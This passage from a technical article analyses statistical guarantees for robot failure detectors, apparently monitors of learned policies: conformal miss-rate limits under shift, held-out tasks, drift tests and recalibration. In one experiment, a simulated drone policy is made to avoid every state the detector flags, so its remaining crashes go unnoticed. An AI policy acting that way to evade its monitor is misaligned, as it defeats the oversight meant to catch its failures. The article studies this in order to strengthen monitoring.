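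Their Theorem VIII.1 has its inequality printed the wrong way round, as an upper limit on the share of failures that the detector catches. With no shift, it would mean that the detector catches at most a share 1 − α, which contradicts their own guarantee of at least 1 − α. The proof in their appendix runs in the right direction. So does the result on which it rests, by Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability*, which is a lower limit on coverage. The correct statement for n labeled failures is

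average miss rate after the shift ≤ α + (n / (n + 1)) × (2d − d²).

With 25 failures, a target α of 5% and a distance d of 10%, this gives 23.3%. A simpler argument gives a tighter limit when the new failure is independent of the labeled ones, as the theorem assumes. Once the threshold is chosen, the failures the detector misses form a fixed set, and by the definition of d, the probability of that set can rise by at most d. The miss rate is therefore at most α + d, or 15% in this example. The same argument works for the high-confidence guarantee. Barber and colleagues' result is looser because it also covers dependent data.

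If the failure modes stay the same and only their shares change, the distance is at most half the sum of the absolute changes in the shares (Feldman and colleagues, Theorem VIII.2). Suppose missed grasps rise from 15% of the arm's failures to 40%, and all other failures together fall from 85% to 60%. The distance is then at most 25%, so a 5% miss rate could rise as high as 30%.

That limit is still too pessimistic for known modes. If the detector misses 5% of all failures and missed grasps make up 15% of them, it can overlook at most a third of the missed grasps. If missed grasps rise to 40% of failures, the overall miss rate is at most 13.3%. In general, the miss rate grows at most by the same factor as the share of the fastest-growing mode. That factor is infinite for a mode that was absent from the labeled failures, so the argument gives no useful limit in that case.

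### The pillar test

Feldman and colleagues checked the theory on their simulated quadcopter by changing which pillars it was likely to hit. Flights that started in the upper half of the room tended to crash into the upper pillars, and flights from the lower half into the lower ones. They calibrated on 25 crashes with a 5% target, with none, a quarter or half of the flights starting in the upper half. They then tested each detector under five mixes, from no starts in the upper half to all of them, and repeated the calibration ten times.

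When the calibration crashes came from both halves, the miss rate stayed near 5% for every test mix. When none came from the upper half, the miss rate rose sharply as flights from that half became more common. Feldman and colleagues call their bound fairly tight in that case, but for an even mix it allows a miss rate of 77%, while by the simpler argument the average cannot exceed 55%.

The good result with a quarter of the flights starting in the upper half came from only about six crashes there. One reason six were enough is that, with 25 crashes and a 5% target, the threshold sits at the lowest crash score, so the detector catches every recorded crash from both halves. If the scores come from held-out failures, this threshold also limits the average miss rate for each mode, because the lowest score overall is never higher than the lowest score within a mode. With six failures in a mode,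 that rate is at most 1/7, or 14%.

The same reasoning applies to the engineer with the Panda arm. If nine of the 60 failures are missed grasps, the rank 2 threshold is never higher than the second-lowest score among those nine. Even if every later failure were a missed grasp, the average miss rate would be at most 2/10, or 20%. The 95% confidence limit would be 43%, because nine failures is a small sample.

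The test favors the method in one respect. The score measures distance to earlier crashes, and the room's pillars are fixed, so a new crash near a known pillar closely resembles the earlier ones. A dropped marker and a dropped lid may be less alike for a robot arm's detector.

### Unfamiliar tasks

Among the sources here, only Podolinsky and colleagues measured how well certified limits on misses hold on new tasks. Of their 14 simulated runs, three held out individual tasks, three held out new combinations of familiar elements, and eight each held out a whole skill, such as pushing buttons or stacking objects. Both limits had held in every certified run on familiar tasks.

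| Limit on false alarms | Certified limit on misses | False alarm limit held | Miss limit held | Measured false alarm rate | Measured miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 85% | 6 of 7 runs | 5 of 7 runs | 10% | 73% |
| 20% | 65% | 5 of 7 | 4 of 7 | 16% | 63% |
| 25% | 65% | 6 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 23% | 51% |
| 30% | 55% | 6 of 7 | 4 of 7 | 25% | 49% |
| 40% | 45% | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 43% | 33% |
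| 50% | 35% | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 59% | 22% |

On unfamiliar tasks, the limit on misses held in 57% to 90% of the certified runs, and the limit on false alarms held in 40% to 86%. The tolerated risk of exceeding either limit was 10%. At the 20% setting, both limits held in at most four of seven runs, and possibly in only two. These shares are rough because the 14 runs contain only ten different sets of unfamiliar tasks. The three runs with new tasks all used the same set, and the three with new combinations also shared one. Podolinsky and colleagues describe the shares as trends, not precise rates.

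The average miss rate still stayed below its limit in every row, but only because the limits were loose. At the 20% setting, the miss rate rose from 42% on familiar tasks to 63% on unfamiliar ones, against a limit of 65%. In the 15%, 30% and 50% rows, it rose by 6 to 17 points. A certified limit of 10% leaves no such margin, and a rise of 6 points could push the miss rate above it.

Podolinsky and colleagues emphasize that their limits held far more often than those of ordinary conformal calibration, whose false alarm target held in at most 21% of runs for targets of 15% or more. Much of the difference seems to come from stricter thresholds. On unfamiliar tasks, conformal thresholds with a 10% target gave 16% false alarms and caught 35% of failures in time, while the certified thresholds with a 20% limit gave 16% and 37%. An engineer could get similar behavior on new tasks by setting a lower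 false alarm target for the simpler conformal method, although it would still not give a limit on misses.

The detector also became worse at telling failures from successes. Averaged over false alarm rates from 0% to 40%, the share of failures it caught in time fell from about two thirds on familiar simulated tasks to 40% on new tasks, 47% on new combinations and 39% on new skills. On the physical arm, the share fell from 48% to 26%. Setting a new threshold for the new tasks can restore a limit on misses, but it causes many more false alarms.

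### An updated policy

Improving the policy can raise the detector's miss rate. Suppose the arm fails in 100 of 1,000 rollouts and the detector misses ten of those failures. An update then eliminates 50 easily detected failures. The detector still misses ten failures per 1,000 rollouts, but its miss rate has risen from 10% to 20%. A limit on the number of missed failures therefore still holds after the update, but a limit on the miss rate may not.

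The change is larger if the policy learns to avoid alarms. Feldman and colleagues tried this by making their simulated drone steer clear of every state that the detector would flag. In 50 flights, the crash rate fell from 52% to 32%, but the remaining crashes clustered at the corners of obstacles, outside the flagged region, so the detector could catch hardly any of them. Before the policy changed, a 10% miss rate meant that about 5% of flights ended in a crash without an alarm. Afterwards, close to 32% did.

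Their solution runs the original policy until an alarm sounds, then switches to a backup controller that steers the drone toward a recorded safe flight. The failures up to the alarm are then of the same kind as the labeled ones, so the limit on misses still applies. Of the 50 flights with this arrangement, 14% crashed. Feldman and colleagues report that over many repetitions the crash rate roughly matched the miss rate times the original failure rate, which is 5% here. This is a rule of thumb because it assumes the backup controller almost always succeeds.

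Retraining a neural network can also make a detector's score unreliable if the detector reads the network's internal activations, because the same activation values may no longer mean the same thing. If that happens, the engineer has to retrain the detector as well as reset the threshold.

### Labelers with different standards

If one person stops the robot at the first wobble and another waits for a collision, their labeled failures come from different distributions. Feldman and colleagues suggest setting a threshold from each person's failures and checking how many of the other person's failures it misses. If both miss rates are near the target, the engineer can pool the failures. If not, the engineer keeps both detectors and sounds the alarm when either one does, which meets the target miss rate for each person's failures.

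With few failures, this check finds only large disagreements. Suppose two people each label 30 failures, and the threshold is the third-lowest score in one person's set. If they agree perfectly on what counts as a failure, the detector will miss about three of the other person's 30 on average, but it will miss seven or more about 7% of the time by chance. The engineer could reasonably suspect a disagreement only after about eight misses, a miss rate of 27%.

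### Sixty failures from six sessions

Sixty failures collected over six afternoons can carry much less information than 60 collected on separate days. Suppose the arm's camera is out of place on one afternoon in ten, and the detector then misses every failure. The chance that the camera was in place on all six of the engineer's afternoons is 0.9^6, or 53%. In that case, the rank 2 threshold will typically miss 3.3% of failures when the camera is in place and all of them when it isn't, or about 13% overall. Under the umbrella algorithm's formula, the chance of a miss rate above 10% is only 1.4%, because the formula treats the 60 failures as independent. If the failures had come from 60 different afternoons, the chance that the camera was in place on all of them would have been 0.2%.

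The safest remedy is to draw one failure at random from each session. *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas, 2018) studies this method for data such as several measurements on each patient. For anyone who needs a guarantee, it recommends a version that repeats the draw and combines the results. But six sessions leave six independent failures. The lowest average miss rate the engineer can then guarantee is 1/7, or 14.3%, and the lowest upper limit on the miss rate at 95% confidence is 39.3%.

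Lee, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, use all the failures but give each session the same total weight. For K sessions, the engineer adds up the share of failures missed in each session, adds 1 and divides by K + 1. The threshold is acceptable if the result is at most α. The miss rate for a failure in a new session is then guaranteed to be at most α on average. Since the result is at least 1/(K + 1), a 10% target needs at least nine sessions and a 5% target at least 19, however many failures each contains. With 19 sessions of four failures each and a 10% target, the detector may miss up to four of the 76 failures.

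*Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (2026) notes in its literature review that setting a limit for the next failure in a session already under way is a separate problem from setting one for a new session. The engineer mostly needs the limit for new sessions, because the arm will run on future days.

Spreading the work out takes no extra robot time. At a 5% failure rate, collecting 60 failures takes 20 hours. The engineer can split those hours into 20 one-hour sessions on different days, setting up the camera and table afresh each time. That would give about three failures per session and meet either minimum.

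### Reweighting the labeled failures

If the engineer knows how the mix of failures has changed, they can weight each labeled failure by its kind's share of failures in deployment divided by its share in the labeled sample. If missed grasps rise from 15% to 40% of failures, each of the nine labeled missed grasps gets a weight of 2.67 and each of the other 51 failures gets 0.71. The weighted sample has the right mix, but by a standard rule of thumb it is only about as informative as 40 unweighted failures. The rule divides the square of the sum of the weights by the sum of their squares.

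Reweighting assumes that the engineer knows each mode's new share of failures and that failures within each mode look the same as before. It also needs at least some labeled failures of every mode, since no weight can make up for a missing one. Feldman and colleagues suggest reweighting as a way to reuse old failures after a change of policy or conditions, but they have not tested it.

Barber and colleagues use weights that don't require knowing the new mix. The engineer decides in advance to give some failures, such as older ones, less weight, and the extra miss rate depends on the weighted average shift. Suppose 30 of the 60 failures date from before a camera change and differ from current failures by a distance of 20%, while the other 30 match current failures. With equal weights, the shift can add up to 17.7 points to the average miss rate. If each older failure counts a quarter as much,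 the shift can add at most 7.0 points, but the lowest target the engineer can choose before adding those points rises from 1.6% to 2.6%.

### Safety margins and separate thresholds

If an engineer knows that at most a share q of deployment failures will belong to new modes, they can allow for the shift by calibrating to a stricter target of (α − q)/(1 − q) on the known modes. For a 10% overall limit and 5% new modes, that target is 5.3%. Sixty labeled failures are just enough to meet it, with the threshold set at the lowest failure score, where the limit on the miss rate is 4.9%. In the earlier example with averages two standard deviations apart, this raises false alarms from about 44% to about 55%. If new modes could make up 10% of failures, no stricter target helps, because the detector could miss all of them and reach the 10% limit on those alone.

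This method's weak point is the choice of q. The labeled failures can suggest a value if conditions stay the same, but the engineer has to rely on judgment for a new task or building.

Calibrating a separate threshold for each failure mode protects against any change in the mix of known modes. But to apply the right threshold, the detector would have to identify the mode before the failure happens. VLA-TuG predicts the mode, but on unfamiliar simulated tasks its prediction at the first alarm was right in 20% to 26% of failures, averaged equally over modes, compared with 14% for guessing. Until such predictions improve, the engineer can use the lowest of the thresholds for all rollouts. This keeps the miss rate within the limit for every known mode, and so for every mix of them. It needs at least 29 failures per mode for a 10% limit, and more if the limits for all modes must hold simultaneously.

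### Watching for drift

Feldman and colleagues suggest comparing each new failure's score with the scores of those already collected. If nothing has changed, the new score is equally likely to take any rank among them, so a run of unusually low ranks is a sign of drift. The engineer can test for drift after every failure using a *supermartingale*, a running total that does not grow on average as long as nothing has changed.

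A simple version uses only misses and catches. The engineer starts with 1 and multiplies it by 2.5 after each missed failure and by 0.83 after each caught one. Each factor is the probability of that outcome at a 25% miss rate divided by its probability at a 10% miss rate. If the true miss rate is 10% or lower, the running product has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. Unlike the exact binomial bound, this test lets the engineer stop as soon as the result looks bad.

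The test is slow because failures are rare. If the miss rate has risen to 25%, the total takes about 32 failures on average to reach 20, or about 650 rollouts at a 5% failure rate. The detector will have missed about eight of those failures. Successes are 19 times as common at that failure rate, so a change in their scores shows up much sooner. Such a change is a reason to look closer, but it doesn't prove that failures have changed. Failures can also change while successes look the same.

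Stopping the arm at an alarm also hides whether that rollout would have failed, so the only certain failures in the log are the ones the detector missed. The drone team described earlier solved this by flying the course again without the detector. Where failures do no damage, the engineer can instead let a random selection of flagged rollouts continue. Without either step, the drift test and any later recalibration will rest on a biased set of failures.

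### Recalibrating after a change

Using failures from the new conditions restores the guarantee without any assumption about how the conditions changed. Luo and colleagues consider this practical, since most of their experiments used about 50 dangerous situations. Computing time is negligible for VLA-TuG, which trains in about seven seconds on one graphics card and sets a threshold in about a millisecond.

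Most of the burden of recalibrating the detector is robot time. At one attempt a minute, collecting 29 failures takes about ten hours if the policy fails in 5% of attempts, and about 48 hours if an update cuts the failure rate to 1%. A team that updates its policy every week might spend more time recalibrating the detector than using the robot. It could instead update less often, or rely on a limit on unannounced failures, which requires no minimum number of failures.

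Combining a few new failures with many old ones would save time, and Neyman–Pearson researchers have begun to study how. Kalan, Neugut and colleagues (2025), in *Neyman-Pearson Classification under Both Null and Alternative Distributions Shift*, point out that a classifier that meets its error limit on old data may not meet it on new data if the protected class, here the failures, has changed. Kalan and Kpotufe (2023) avoided this problem in their earlier paper, *Tight Rates in Supervised Outlier Transfer Learning*, by letting only the other class change. For a robot detector, that class is the successes, and a change in them affects the false alarm rate but not the miss rate.

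The newer method finds the strictest limit on the old failures that still allows a good result on the new data, then chooses only among detectors that meet it. Kalan and colleagues prove that, up to constant factors, this is never worse than using the new data alone and is better when the old data are relevant. The engineer doesn't have to know beforehand whether they are.

However, the proof allows the miss rate to exceed its target by an amount proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of new failures. With ten new failures, that amount is about 32 percentage points times a constant. Old failures can reduce the excess, but the engineer can't tell by how much without knowing how the old and new failures are related. To certify a limit on the miss rate after a policy update, the engineer still needs the full minimum number of new failures.
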